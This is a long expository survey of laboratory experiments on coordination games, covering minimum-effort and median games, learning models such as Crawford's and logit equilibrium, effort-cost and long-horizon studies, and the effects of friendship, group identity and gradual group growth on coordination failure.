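Crawford estimated the model from the experiments and found that strategic uncertainty started high and declined steadily towards zero. This pattern fits both the large minimum-effort groups and the median groups without assuming that the two sets of students thought differently. In his view, theories that pick an equilibrium from the payoffs alone miss this because they assume away the differences in belief that produce the drift.

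The model also accounts for the reshuffled pairs of 1990, whose efforts varied without a trend. With a cost ratio of one half, a student should raise effort as long as more than half of the possible partners would match it. The best choice is therefore the median of the whole population, even though the minimum of each pair determines the payoffs, so the model predicts no drift. Convergence was slow because each student learned only the minimum of their own pair, a poor guide to the population's median.

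A rival account holds that players repeat whatever has paid well in the past, without working out what would have been best. Crawford reports that such models adjust about ten times too slowly in these games. The students seem to have understood that they should match the announced statistic, and needed only to learn what it would be.

### The continental divide

In the 1991 game, any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, so a group that stays where it started might show little more than inertia. In *Adaptive behavior and coordination failure*, Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio (1997) ran a harder test of whether groups that start close together move apart. Economists call their design the continental divide game, after the ridge where rain falling a few metres apart drains to different oceans.

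The ridge corresponds to a separatrix, the boundary between two basins of attraction. The experimenters predicted its location using a learning rule called fictitious play, in which a player treats past rounds as a sample of what the others will do and chooses the best reply to that sample. In Crawford's equation, β_t then shrinks over time, because each new announcement is a smaller part of the evidence. Players' best replies push the statistic further down if most of them expect it to be just below the boundary, and further up if most expect it to be just above.

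Small differences therefore grow, whereas in the median game they persist. Suppose a group's distance from the boundary increases by half every round. Two groups that start 0.4 steps from it, on opposite sides, are 0.8 steps apart at first and about six steps apart five rounds later.

Van Huyck and colleagues found that, as predicted, small differences in initial conditions determined which equilibrium a group reached. Some groups provided striking examples of coordination failure. This is stronger evidence for history dependence than the 1991 results, because learning moved these groups away from where they started and towards different equilibria, one of which was better for everyone.

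### Precedents set by chance

Another possible explanation for the 1991 results is that some groups contained more cautious people, who chose low efforts in the first round and would have kept doing so whatever the first median had been. Al-Ubaydli separated the two explanations in *How Large Looms the Ghost of the Past?* (2011) by using chance to set the precedent.

His game had a safe choice, which always paid $3, and a risky choice, which paid $5 if most of the group chose it and $1 otherwise. The risky choice was therefore the better bet for anyone who thought a majority was more likely than not to choose it. In some sessions, seven people played together for two rounds, and then two random groups of three played a third round. In the others, three people played the first two rounds with four computers, which all made the same randomly determined choice and, as the majority, decided the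 outcome of both rounds. The three people then played the third round without the computers.

| Outcome of the first two rounds | Groups of three | Still there in round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, set by people | 6 | 6 |
| Bad, set by people | 6 | 6 |
| Good, set by computers | 9 | 9 |
| Bad, set by computers | 10 | 3 |

The precedent decided the outcome every time people had set it, but seven of the ten groups given a bad precedent by chance escaped it as soon as the computers left. By this measure, the precedent itself changed the chance of a good outcome by 30 percentage points, compared with an apparent 100 points in the all-human sessions. There were few groups, and the 30-point effect is only marginally significant (p = 0.08). The twelve all-human groups also came from six original groups, so they are not twelve independent cases.

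Al-Ubaydli found some support for the explanation based on caution. He measured attitudes to risk with separate lotteries, on a scale where 1 means indifference to risk and lower numbers mean more caution. In the all-human sessions, people who opened with the safe choice averaged 0.52 and those who opened with the risky one averaged 0.67.

But a precedent set by a computer is also weaker evidence about people. Players knew from the instructions (printed in an earlier version of the paper, Al-Ubaydli 2009) that the first majority did not reflect what the other humans had chosen. By the second round everyone could expect the others to follow the computers, but only because the computers were sure to be the majority. A bad outcome in an all-human group shows that several members held back. In Crawford's model, players use the past to predict one another, so a record of other people's choices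 should count for more. The effect of a precedent among people is therefore probably somewhere between the two estimates. Caution explains some of the persistence in the median games, and the first round still matters.

### The two games also differ in their penalties

The contrast between the 1990 and 1991 experiments looks like a clean comparison of the minimum with the median. Devetag and Ortmann object that the payoffs changed in a second way as well. If N is the group minimum, the payoff in the minimum-effort game can be rewritten as

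0.10·N − 0.10·(e − N) + 0.60.

This matches the median formula except for the penalty, which here rises in a straight line. The penalties in cents are:

| Steps away from the statistic | Minimum-effort game | Median game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 45 |
| 6 | 60 | 180 |

The median game penalizes small misses less than the minimum-effort game does, and large misses much more. A student who chooses 7 when everyone else chooses 1 earns 10 cents in the minimum-effort game but loses $1.10 in the median game. Devetag and Ortmann argue that these penalties offset the greater safety of the median, perhaps completely. They suspect that the prospect of losses kept first choices close to the secure effort of 3. This would explain why fewer students opened with 7 in the median game, even though one low effort could do much less damage there.

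The penalties could also affect play after the first round. If a large miss carries a very large penalty, players may bunch together sooner, and in Crawford's model a group that bunches sooner drifts less. The squared penalty might therefore partly explain why the median groups were stable.

Groups in the 1991 variants also stayed at their first median when any miss, large or small, earned them nothing, so history dependence does not require a squared penalty. It is still unknown how a large group would play a minimum-effort game with a squared penalty.

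Giving the median game the plain effort cost of the minimum-effort game would not equalise the two games, because common efforts above the lowest would no longer be equilibria. If all nine players chose 5, any one of them could drop to 1 and save the cost of four units without lowering the median. Goeree and Holt did use an effort cost in both a minimum and a median game, with groups of three that changed every round, and found that players chose high effort more often in both when it cost less.

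Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin made a more direct comparison in 2001. According to Devetag and Ortmann, they varied only group size (five or seven players) and whether the second-lowest or the fourth-lowest effort counted. Both affected choices from the first round, and which effort counted had the larger effect. The number of low efforts a group can tolerate therefore matters independently of the group's size.

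These players could choose among 101 effort levels and had about twice the usual number of rounds. In some treatments their efforts rose gradually instead of staying where they began. Devetag and Ortmann think that small steps let players experiment without losing much, and that the extra rounds gave them time to do so. They think the same features may also have helped some groups in the continental divide game.

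## The effort-cost experiments: payoffs move behaviour without changing the equilibria

In most of the experiments described so far, a unit of effort cost half of what it could earn. Changing that ratio to any other value between 0 and 1 leaves the equilibria the same, but in the laboratory it changes players' behaviour a great deal. The set of equilibria therefore can't fully explain what players do.

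In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had 50 students at the University of Virginia play a two-person version of the game. Each student chose an effort, a whole number from 110 to 170, and received, in cents, the lower of the two efforts minus c times their own. Every student played once with c = 0.1 and once with c = 0.9, with other games in between.

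Choices clustered at 170, the best equilibrium, when the effort cost was low, but the most common choice was 110, the worst equilibrium, when the cost was high. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2026) puts the share of high-cost choices at 110 at about half.

The effort cost, c, determines whether choosing too much or too little effort loses more money. When c is 0.1, a student who chooses 170 when the partner chooses 110 earns 6 cents less than by matching the partner, while a student who chooses 110 when the partner chooses 170 earns 54 cents less. When c is 0.9, the two figures swap. The students had no earlier rounds of this game to learn from, so they must have worked this out by reasoning.

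### Repeated play in pairs and groups of three

In the 2005 experiments, Goeree and Holt had students play ten rounds so that they could learn, with new random pairs every round. There were six sessions of ten students each. Students could choose any effort from 110 to 170, including fractions, and saw their partner's choice afterwards. The effort cost was 0.25 in three sessions and 0.75 in the other three.

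Average efforts in both treatments began near 140, the middle of the scale, and had clearly separated by the fifth round. In the last three rounds, every choice in the low-cost sessions was above 140 and almost every choice in the high-cost sessions was below it. The low-cost average was then 159 and the high-cost average was 126. Two extra sessions ran for twenty rounds, and their averages stopped moving towards the ends of the scale after the sixth or seventh round. The students seem to have settled into a pattern in which choices still varied, rather than moving slowly towards 110 or 170.

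Goeree and Holt then reshuffled twelve students into groups of three each round, with an effort cost of 0.1 in one session and 0.5 in another. Effort started between 140 and 150 in both sessions. It rose to 170 in the low-cost session and stayed there after round 7, but fell to roughly 130 in the high-cost session. In earlier experiments with fixed groups and a cost ratio of one half, adding a third player had caused most of the decline in coordination. At a cost of 0.1, groups of three coordinated on the best equilibrium even though their members changed every round.

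### Logit equilibrium

A player who copied the last partner's effort would ignore the cost of effort, but one who considered all possible partners would take it into account. In a pair, choosing a higher effort is worthwhile only if the probability that the partner will match it is at least the cost ratio, c. The best choice is therefore an effort that only a quarter of the others reach when c is 0.25, and one that three quarters reach when c is 0.75.

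First-round choices in the 2005 experiment were spread fairly evenly across the scale, so the best reply was about 155 when the effort cost was low and about 125 when it was high. As players move towards those values, the best reply rises further in the low-cost case and falls further in the high-cost case. There was no such drift in the 1990 experiment with reshuffled pairs, where the cost ratio was one half.

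To predict how far the movement goes, Goeree and Holt use logit equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often but not always. The probability of choosing effort e is proportional to

exp(π(e)/μ),

where π(e) is the expected payoff from e, given how the others choose, and μ measures the noise. The others follow the same rule, so everyone's probabilities must be consistent with everyone else's. If μ is very large, players choose almost at random. If it is close to zero, they almost always choose the best reply. Goeree and Holt estimated μ at 7.4 cents from the last three rounds of the two-player sessions. At that level, players choose an effort about twice as often as one that earns 5 cents less on average.

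Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Minimum-effort coordination games*, show that the minimum-effort game has only one logit equilibrium, although it has infinitely many Nash equilibria when efforts can be fractions. They also show that a higher effort cost shifts efforts down in the logit equilibrium, which it does not do in the randomised Nash equilibria.

The logit equilibrium maximises the average value of the potential function plus μ times the entropy, a measure of how widely choices are spread. As noise shrinks, the entropy term matters less and play concentrates where the potential function is greatest. Players don't need to know about the potential function to reach the equilibrium. In Anderson, Goeree and Holt's *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium* (2004), noisy adjustment towards higher payoffs is stable in every game that has a potential function.

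### The switching point

Write F(e) for the share of players who choose less than e, and f(e) for the density of choices at e. For a group of n, the logit condition is

μ · f′(e) = f(e) · [(1 − F(e))^(n−1) − c].

The square bracket is the expected gain from one more unit of effort. Adding up both sides over the whole scale gives

μ · [f(170) − f(110)] = 1/n − c.

The threshold is 1/n because, when n people choose in the same way, each has a one in n chance of being the lowest, and only the lowest can raise the minimum. If c is below 1/n, choices are therefore denser at the top of the scale than at the bottom, however noisy the players are. The threshold is one half for pairs and one third for groups of three, and the potential function gives the same values.

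Goeree and Holt used the noise level from the pairs to predict six new sessions, including four in which the median of three efforts set the benefit:

| Benefit depends on | Cost c | n × c | Predicted average | Average in the last three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower of two | 0.25 | 0.5 | 154 | 159 |
| Lower of two | 0.75 | 1.5 | 126 | 126 |
| Lowest of three | 0.10 | 0.3 | 154 | about 170 |
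| Lowest of three | 0.50 | 1.5 | 129 | close to 129 |
| Median of three | 0.10 | | 150 | 157 |
| Median of three | 0.40 | | 140 | 136 and 138 |
| Median of three | 0.60 | | 130 | 113 |

The first two rows were used to estimate μ, so only the other rows test the model's predictions. The predicted direction is right every time, but the observed averages are usually more extreme than predicted. In the median-game sessions at the middle effort cost, choices were also more spread out than the averages suggest, with about two thirds of the final choices within 10 of the top or bottom of the scale. The logit model does predict two peaks at this cost.

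These experiments support a switch in behaviour somewhere between the tested costs, but they don't show exactly where. For groups of three, another account puts the switch at a different cost. If players aim at the best reply to the whole population and miss equally often in both directions, as in Crawford's model, efforts drift upwards only when c is below one quarter. The tested costs of 0.1 and 0.5 lie on either side of both thresholds, so we cannot use them to tell the two accounts apart.

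For pairs, the threshold of one half doesn't depend on logit choice. *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics of minimum-effort coordination games* (Li, Cong and Wang, 2018) models a population in which players with higher payoffs leave more offspring, and some offspring adopt a random effort level. When these mutations are rare, the highest effort is the most common if the cost ratio is below one half, and the lowest effort is the most common if the ratio is above one half.

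A single noise level doesn't fit the one-shot game well. With μ at 7.4 and c at 0.9, the logit equation gives a probability of only about 5% for choosing exactly 110, but about half of the students chose it. Students may have been drawn to the ends of the scale for their own sake. Goeree and Holt later allowed fractional efforts partly to discourage such extreme choices.

Kovach and Tserenjigmid suggest that players favour options that cannot cause much regret, and add a bonus for such options to the logit formula. In this game, the most a player can regret choosing effort e at effort cost c is the larger of c(e − 110) and (1 − c)(170 − e). The efforts with below-average regret run from 110 to 140 at the high cost and from 140 to 170 at the low cost. This fits the direction of the switch, but regret at the high cost is smallest at 116, so regret does not explain why so many students chose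 110.

### Learning from small samples of past play

In a logit equilibrium, players respond to how the whole population behaves, but real players often know only a few past rounds. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2025), in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*, study newcomers who look at a sample of past play and choose the best reply to it. In two-player, two-choice coordination games, the population almost always settles on one choice when all newcomers use the same sample size, larger than one. If some use small samples and others use large ones, miscoordination can persist.

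Their analysis of the minimum-effort game uses two effort levels. Suppose nearly everyone makes the high effort, and a newcomer learns the lowest effort in k earlier games. If one of those games failed, the newcomer estimates that high effort succeeds (k − 1)/k of the time. Low effort then looks better if that estimate is below the effort cost c, which means k is less than 1/(1 − c). One failure therefore deters only newcomers who have seen a single game when c is 0.25, but also deters those who have seen two or three when c is 0.75.

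Group size also matters, because one player's low effort lowers the minimum recorded for the whole group. With a cost ratio of one half, low effort spreads from a few isolated cases in groups of fifteen if more than one newcomer in fifteen relies on a single earlier game. In pairs, it spreads only if more than half of newcomers do.

Miscoordination can persist, for example, in pairs with c = 0.25. Suppose 60% of newcomers look at one earlier pair and make low effort if it failed, while the other 40% know how the whole population behaves. If a third of the population makes low effort, an earlier pair has failed with probability 1 − (2/3)², or 5/9. One third of all newcomers (0.6 × 5/9) therefore make low effort, which keeps the share constant. The well-informed 40% keep making high effort because two thirds of their partners do, and high effort is their best choice whenever more than a quarter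 do. The two members of a pair then choose differently in four ninths of games.

Arigapudi and colleagues find a similar effect when they give players different amounts of logit noise. In one of their numerical examples, equal noise sustains miscoordination only if 27% of players would go against a nearly unanimous population, while 8% is enough with unequal noise. The effort-cost experiments gave all players in a session the same kind of feedback, so they do not test this explanation. Arigapudi and colleagues propose telling some players about the whole population and others only about their own partners.

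### Fixed groups under five costs

In *Comparative Statics of the Minimum-Effort Coordination Game*, Myung and Romero (2013) tested a wider range of costs in groups of four that stayed together for 15 rounds. Sixty students at UCLA each played in five successive groups, with a randomly assigned cost each time. They chose effort levels from 1 to 7. Each one-unit increase in the group's minimum effort was worth 1,000 francs, the experiment's currency. After each round, students learned only their group's minimum.

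| Cost ratio | Average effort, last five rounds | Players making a best reply, first five rounds | Average payoff per round, in francs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.92 | 46% | 9,791 |
| 0.50 | 4.46 | 48% | 7,489 |
| 0.90 | 1.19 | 69% | 5,653 |
| 0.95 | 1.26 | 69% | 5,560 |
| 0.99 | 1.06 | 75% | 5,650 |

Higher costs lowered effort but brought groups into agreement sooner. Myung and Romero explain that players who exceed the minimum lose little when effort is cheap, so they keep doing so, but they soon stop when effort is expensive. Higher costs also reduce the gain from coordinating on high effort. At a ratio of 0.99, each player earns only 60 francs more when everyone chooses 7 than when everyone chooses 1, compared with 3,000 francs more at a ratio of one half.

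Faster agreement can make up for the higher cost. Over all 15 rounds, payoffs were slightly higher at a cost of 0.99 than at 0.95, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The difference was clearer in the students' last three groups, where they earned 416 francs more per round at 0.99 over the first five rounds (p = 0.01). These tests treat the four members of a group as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence.

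Average efforts do not fit the switching point well. With four players, the switching point is a cost ratio of one quarter, so efforts should differ sharply between ratios of 0.05 and 0.50. They hardly differed, and the large fall came between 0.50 and 0.90. One likely reason is that these groups stayed together, so high effort was also an investment in later rounds, which the logit calculation leaves out.

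### Identical groups that end differently

Average efforts at the two lowest costs also conceal large differences between groups. In the last five rounds, about 87% of players were making a best reply to the rest of their group, so most groups had settled. Yet across groups at a given cost, individual efforts had a standard deviation of about 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. Together, these figures imply that groups with the same payoffs had mostly converged on different equilibria, although Myung and Romero present the spread as a lack of convergence.

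The 2005 pairs show the same problem on a smaller scale. The three high-cost sessions ended with averages of 112, 131 and 135, while the logit model predicts 126. In the model, individual choices have a standard deviation of 12, so the average of ten independent players should have a standard deviation of about 4. The session average of 112 is therefore much too low to be ordinary noise. Goeree and Holt note that the first three rounds of that session were more extreme than those of the other two, and suggest that this made the students more pessimistic. They acknowledge that their equilibrium model does not capture such history dependence.

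A model with constant noise cannot explain why identical groups end up at different effort levels, because it has only one equilibrium for each set of payoffs and its adjustment process leads there from any starting point. In the laboratory, however, noise does not always stay constant. In the low-cost session with groups of three, it vanished once everyone reached an effort of 170. If players' errors and doubts shrink as they learn, as in Crawford's model, a group's effort can settle while its first few rounds still influence it. The cost of effort then changes the odds of a good outcome, but chance differences in early play still lead groups to different results. Crawford's model gives only those odds and cannot predict which of several identical groups will succeed.

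## The long-horizon experiments and the dispute over how common failure is

Most of the groups described so far played for 20 rounds or fewer, and those that settled on low effort might have recovered with more rounds. *Time horizon and equilibrium selection in tacit coordination games* (Berninghaus and Ehrhart, 1998) tested this with students in Karlsruhe, who played in groups of eight for 10, 30 or 90 rounds. Players chose among nine effort levels, and the cost ratio was one half. One of six groups reached the best equilibrium in the 10-round games, three of six in the 30-round games and five of six in the 90-round games. In the experiments Weber collected, by contrast, all five groups of eight had a minimum of 1 by the fifth round.

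Each version had only six groups, so luck could account for some of the difference. If the number of rounds had no effect, the successes in the 10-round and 90-round versions would still split this unevenly about 8% of the time. The average minimum is stronger evidence, since it rose from 2.3 with 10 rounds to 4.8 with 30 and 6.7 with 90.

### Why more rounds might help

As with the fixed pairs of 1990, early high effort can be an investment, and a longer game gives it more time to pay off. Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe formalize this in their *Online Appendix for “Do We All Coordinate in the Long Run?”* by comparing two plans for a player whose group starts below the top effort. A cautious player matches the last announced minimum for the rest of the game. An ambitious player chooses the top effort for s rounds, then matches the minimum.

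Let p be the chance that any one of the other players is ambitious. For a group of n playing T rounds, with a and b as before, the ambitious plan earns more on average if

p^(n−1) > b·s / [a·s + (a − b)(T − 1 − s)].

The numerator reflects the loss from a failed attempt, which doesn't depend on the length of the game. The denominator grows with the number of rounds, so a longer game requires less confidence in the other players. Suppose a player in the Karlsruhe game is willing to try for two rounds. This is worthwhile only if he thinks each of the other seven is at least 78% likely to do the same in a 10-round game, 68% in a 30-round game and 58% in a 90-round game.

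The Karlsruhe experiment doesn't isolate this mechanism, because Berninghaus and Ehrhart kept total earnings roughly constant, so a round in the 90-round version was worth only a ninth as much as a round in the 10-round version. Multiplying a and b by the same number leaves their ratio in the formula unchanged, but people may experiment more freely when a bad round costs them almost nothing. Weber attributed the result to the change in incentives, and Devetag and Ortmann also read it as evidence that cheaper exploration helps. The time allowed for each decision also varied, from 90 seconds in the shortest version to 10 seconds in the longest. If a player did nothing in that time, the computer repeated their previous choice.

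### The Copenhagen test

*Do we all coordinate in the long run?* (Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe, 2023) varied the number of rounds and the stakes independently. In 2013, 312 participants in Copenhagen were randomly assigned to 78 groups of four, which played either 10 or 50 rounds at either low or high stakes. High stakes were five times low stakes, with a maximum payoff of about $0.81 per round instead of $0.16. Players chose efforts from 1 to 7 and learned only their group's minimum and their own payoff.

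The final minimums were as follows:

| Rounds | Stakes | Groups | Ended at 1 | Ended at 2 to 6 | Ended at 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Low | 17 | 13 | 2 | 2 | 1.88 |
| 10 | High | 21 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 2.10 |
| 50 | Low | 19 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 2.16 |
| 50 | High | 21 | 14 | 5 | 2 | 2.24 |

Only 3 of the 38 short groups and 4 of the 40 long groups reached the best equilibrium. Stakes made no clear difference either. In the long games, players changed their efforts more often at low stakes (29% of the time) than at high stakes (18%), but this extra experimenting did not lead to better outcomes.

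The experiment was large enough to detect an effect like the one in Karlsruhe. Gärtner and colleagues calculate that it had at least a 94% chance of detecting the 1998 difference between 10 and 30 rounds, and more than a 99.9% chance of detecting the difference between 10 and 90. In the comparison closest to the 1998 design, between short games at high stakes and long games at low stakes, the chance of detecting the smaller difference ranged from 71% to more than 99.9%, depending on the measure of effort. These figures are somewhat high because they apply differences from a nine-step scale to a seven-step one. But the full sample had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.3 to 1.8 steps, and the averages in the table differ by much less than that.

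Players in the short games changed groups every ten rounds. Nearly all sessions ended with ten unexpected high-stakes rounds, which everyone played in their existing groups. Average effort jumped at each of these restarts, even when the group stayed the same, but fell back within a few rounds. Players seem to have treated a restart as a chance to try again, but too few kept their effort high for the increase to last.

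Two other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Measuring “Group Cohesion” to Reveal the Power of Social Relationships*, Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2022) had eight groups of four strangers play a game with costly effort for 50 rounds. All eight became stuck at the lowest effort, six of them by round 4 and the last by round 22. In a 2018 experiment described by Gärtner and colleagues, Leng and colleagues let players revise their efforts every 0.3 seconds for a minute and repeated this ten times. Their groups did no better than groups playing ordinary rounds. But most of the important changes came at the start of each minute, so this experiment may be closer to a ten-round game than to a very long one.

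### Why Karlsruhe and Copenhagen differed

First-round choices were similar in the two experiments, but players adjusted differently afterwards. Gärtner and colleagues counted how players changed their efforts from one round to the next:

| Experiment | Players at the minimum who moved up | Players above the minimum who moved down |
|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe, 10 rounds | 48% | 43% |
| Karlsruhe, 30 rounds | 68% | 31% |
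| Karlsruhe, 90 rounds | 62% | 21% |
| Copenhagen, 10 rounds, low stakes | 24% | 61% |
| Copenhagen, 10 rounds, high stakes | 18% | 62% |
| Copenhagen, 50 rounds, low stakes | 19% | 51% |
| Copenhagen, 50 rounds, high stakes | 8% | 71% |

In Karlsruhe the lowest players often raised their effort to match the others, while in Copenhagen they mostly kept theirs low and the others reduced their effort to match. When Gärtner and colleagues asked the participants to explain their choices, many said they had deliberately started low, and very few said they had tried to raise their effort later.

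Part of the difference is a result of success rather than a cause of it. The table counts members of a group that has reached the top as players above the minimum. The Karlsruhe groups that stayed at the top for many rounds therefore add many players who had no reason to move down, and the Copenhagen groups stuck at 1 add many who saw little point in moving up. This matters less in the 10-round games, where only one Karlsruhe group reached the top. Even there, the lowest players in Karlsruhe moved up at least twice as often as those in Copenhagen, a gap that the number of rounds cannot explain.

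The games also differed. Copenhagen's groups were half the size, which should have made coordination easier, but its cost ratio was two thirds rather than one half, which should have made it harder. In a single round, these differences nearly cancel. For an extra unit of effort to be worthwhile, a player had to be 87% confident that each of the others would match it in Copenhagen, and 91% confident in Karlsruhe. Over the whole game, Copenhagen's conditions were more favourable. For an ambitious plan with two rounds of trying to beat a cautious one, the required confidence was only 42% in Copenhagen's 50-round game, compared with 58% in Karlsruhe's 90-round game.

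Group size and cost therefore don't readily explain why the long Copenhagen groups failed, but the default rule might. In Karlsruhe, a player above the minimum who did nothing stayed at the same effort level, which may have given the lowest players time to catch up. In Copenhagen, players had to make a new choice every round. Nobody has tested this explanation separately. The 1998 result may hold under its own conditions, but a longer game does not reliably move groups out of low effort.

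People may still be willing to make the early sacrifices that the mechanism requires. In *Leading to Efficient Coordination*, Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2022) asked players in a long minimum-effort game what minimum they expected from the others. Many systematically chose higher efforts than that. Such players can raise the group's minimum only if those choosing the lowest efforts respond by increasing them, and in Copenhagen they seldom did.

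### Is failure common or exceptional?

The economist Colin Camerer concluded in a 2003 survey of behavioural game theory that coordination failure is common. Devetag and Ortmann quote this at the start of their own survey but conclude that failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it.

Their case rests on the many changes to the standard game that improve results. Groups do better when effort costs less, when the best equilibrium pays more, when players can move in smaller steps, and when they can talk beforehand. Charging a fee to play can also help. When Cachon and Camerer did this in 1996, low efforts became certain to lose money, so players avoided them and reached the best equilibrium in both minimum and median games.

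Another of their examples is a stag-hunt experiment by Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio in 2000. Players in groups of eight played 75 rounds of two-person games. The value of the safe choice changed every round, and the experimenters scrambled the labels so that players could not simply repeat an earlier choice. When the safe choice was worth more than half the value of a successful hunt, risk dominance favoured playing safe. Even then, players chose the stag 65% of the time in the first ten rounds and about 90% of the time in the last ten.

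Devetag and Ortmann add that many of these changes make the laboratory more like ordinary life. Outside the laboratory, people can usually talk to and watch one another, and they repeatedly face similar problems rather than identical ones. An experiment with anonymous, silent players may therefore exaggerate how often groups fail.

This is a good argument that groups can avoid failure, but a weaker one that they usually do. Experimenters choose treatments they expect to help, so the number of successful treatments does not show how many real groups work under such conditions. Devetag and Ortmann accept that a survey of experiments cannot settle how widespread failure is. They would like researchers to base costs and other features of the game on data from real situations, which few had done. One treatment on their list, playing more rounds at lower stakes, has also lost much of its support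 since the Copenhagen test.

The evidence supports Camerer's claim well for the groups that experimenters usually recruit. In Copenhagen, 55 of the 78 groups ended at the lowest effort, even though each had only four members. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how closely such groups resemble those outside experiments, and later studies have varied who the players are and how well they know one another.

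### Differences between subject pools

Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *Maximum effort in the minimum-effort game*, had earlier run standard experiments in Copenhagen and found some of the best coordination in this literature. Groups often reached the best equilibrium, even with six members, whereas none of the ten groups of six in the data Weber collected had done so by the fifth round. In the Copenhagen experiments, groups with more Danes had higher minimum efforts.

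Gärtner and colleagues chose a higher cost of effort, partly because of this result, to make coordination difficult. Danish participants again started with higher efforts, but groups with more Danes did no better in the end. The Danes also reported more trust and patience than the other participants, and once the analysis controlled for such traits, nationality no longer clearly predicted first choices. The best predictor of a group's final minimum was its average score on a short test of whether people check an intuitive but wrong answer.

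Engelmann and Normann used a cost ratio of one half, while Gärtner and colleagues used two thirds. Danish optimism may be enough to sustain high effort at the lower cost but not at the higher one. However, the experiments took place seven years apart and differed in other ways, so the advantage may instead be unreliable.

### Groups of friends

Most laboratory groups consist of strangers, whereas colleagues, relatives and teammates share a history. Gächter and colleagues asked students in Nottingham to come in fours with people they knew. They kept 47 of these foursomes together and split up others to form 18 groups of non-friends. The groups played eight rounds with five effort levels and a cost ratio of five sixths. At that ratio, an extra unit of effort is worthwhile only if a player is about 94% confident that each of the three others will match it.

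By the last round, 16 of the 18 groups of non-friends had a minimum of 1. Gächter and colleagues measured each group's closeness by having every member rate how close they felt to each of the others, from 1 to 7, and averaging the four members' lowest ratings. An extra point of closeness went with a final minimum about half a step higher. The 16 closest groups kept up their effort over the eight rounds, while effort fell in the remaining 49. Many of those 49 were groups of friends, so friendship often did not sustain effort at this cost.

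Close and distant groups reached agreement at about the same rate, so closeness mainly affected which equilibrium they settled on. A laboratory in Birmingham repeated the experiment with 69 new groups in a preregistered study and found the same pattern. It also measured what players expected of their group and how willing they were to give up money for others. Expectations explained most of the link between closeness and effort, and generosity explained little. Friends seem to do better mainly because they are more confident in one another, as one would expect if strategic uncertainty causes the failures among strangers.

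Closeness was not randomly assigned, so something else about close groups could explain their success. But the closeness ratings were not a result of doing well in the game, since in a separate experiment with 43 groups, ratings from a week before play were almost the same as those from afterwards.

### Shared identity and its replication

Experimenters can assign a group identity at random, which allows a cleaner test of cause and effect. In *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection* (2011), Chen and Chen used the two-person game with efforts from 110 to 170 and a cost of 0.75, at which effort normally drifts down. They divided students at the University of Michigan into a red and a green group and had them play 50 rounds with changing partners. In some sessions students played only with members of their own group, and in others only with members of the other group.

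The colours alone had no significant effect. In other sessions the students first spent ten minutes chatting online with their own group about which of two artists had painted a pair of pictures. When these students then played with members of their own group, all three sessions moved towards the best equilibrium. Their efforts were about 24 points higher than in comparison sessions without groups, where half the students had worked on the pictures alone and the other half had no such task.

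Chen and Chen explain this by supposing that players care about their partners' earnings. If a player puts weight α on the partner's payoff and 1 − α on their own, the benefit of a higher minimum stays the same because both players receive it, but the cost of the player's own effort falls to 0.75(1 − α). For a pair, the potential function favours high effort when this cost is below one half, which requires α above one third. But the design allows another explanation. Students who played only within their own group met the same people more often, because they had five possible partners while those in the comparison sessions had eleven.

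Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments from two leading journals, including Chen and Chen's. They gave each replication at least a 90% chance of detecting the original effect. Eleven succeeded, and the average effect was about two thirds of the original size. Chen and Chen's was among the seven that failed. In that replication, with 168 students at the National University of Singapore, playing with one's own group instead of the other group raised effort by only 5 points, which could easily be due to chance. Results from smaller samples tended not to replicate as often, and Chen and Chen's original comparison had used 72 students in six sessions. The Karlsruhe result warrants similar caution because it rests on six groups per version.

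The Singapore replication may have failed because of how students learned the rules of the game. In Michigan the experimenters read the rules aloud, so every student knew the others had heard them. In Singapore each student read the rules privately on a screen. When researchers ran new sessions at the same university in 2017 and read the rules aloud, the effect returned, at 27 points.

That explanation fits the idea that players hold back when they are unsure what others understand. But new sessions at Nanyang Technological University, also in Singapore, compared the two procedures directly. The own-group effect was 10 points with the rules read aloud and 8 points without. Most of the evidence that reading aloud matters therefore comes from comparing sessions run by different experimenters in different years.

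## Using history: growing small groups and repairing failed ones

In large groups of strangers, effort falls before the group can build a record of high effort. Weber avoided this by starting with pairs, which usually reach the best equilibrium if the partners stay together, and then adding people until the group was large.

### Growing a group from a pair

For each session, Weber brought together 12 students to play the seven-effort game for 22 rounds, with a cost ratio of one half. Only two played at first. A third joined after five or six rounds and the rest followed, almost always one at a time, so that all 12 were playing in the last four or five rounds. Every student received the schedule of arrivals at the start. Waiting students earned a fixed amount per round, which Weber kept in a sealed envelope until the end so that it could not suggest a particular effort.

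In nine sessions the waiting students sat in the same room and saw the group's minimum on the board after every round. The players therefore knew that each newcomer had seen the group's whole record. In three other sessions the waiting students stayed in a separate room and joined without knowing anything about the earlier rounds. The table compares these groups with the five that Weber started at full size, using the fourth round in which all 12 students played:

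| | Groups | Group minimums | Students choosing 7 | Students choosing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started with 12 players | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 5% | 22% |
| Grown, newcomers knew the record | 9 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 | 30% | 31% |
| Grown, newcomers did not know it | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0% | 97% |

The pairs did well in both conditions. Eleven of the twelve held a minimum of 7 for at least two rounds in a row before anyone joined them, and the other held 6. Results after that depended on whether the newcomers knew the group's record. When they did, three of the nine groups kept a minimum of 7 up to 12 players, and two more reached full size with minimums of 5 and 3 and held them for several rounds. The other four fell to 1, three of them by the time the last student joined. These four still stayed above 1 until they had at least nine members, which is larger than most of the groups that had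 failed in earlier experiments.

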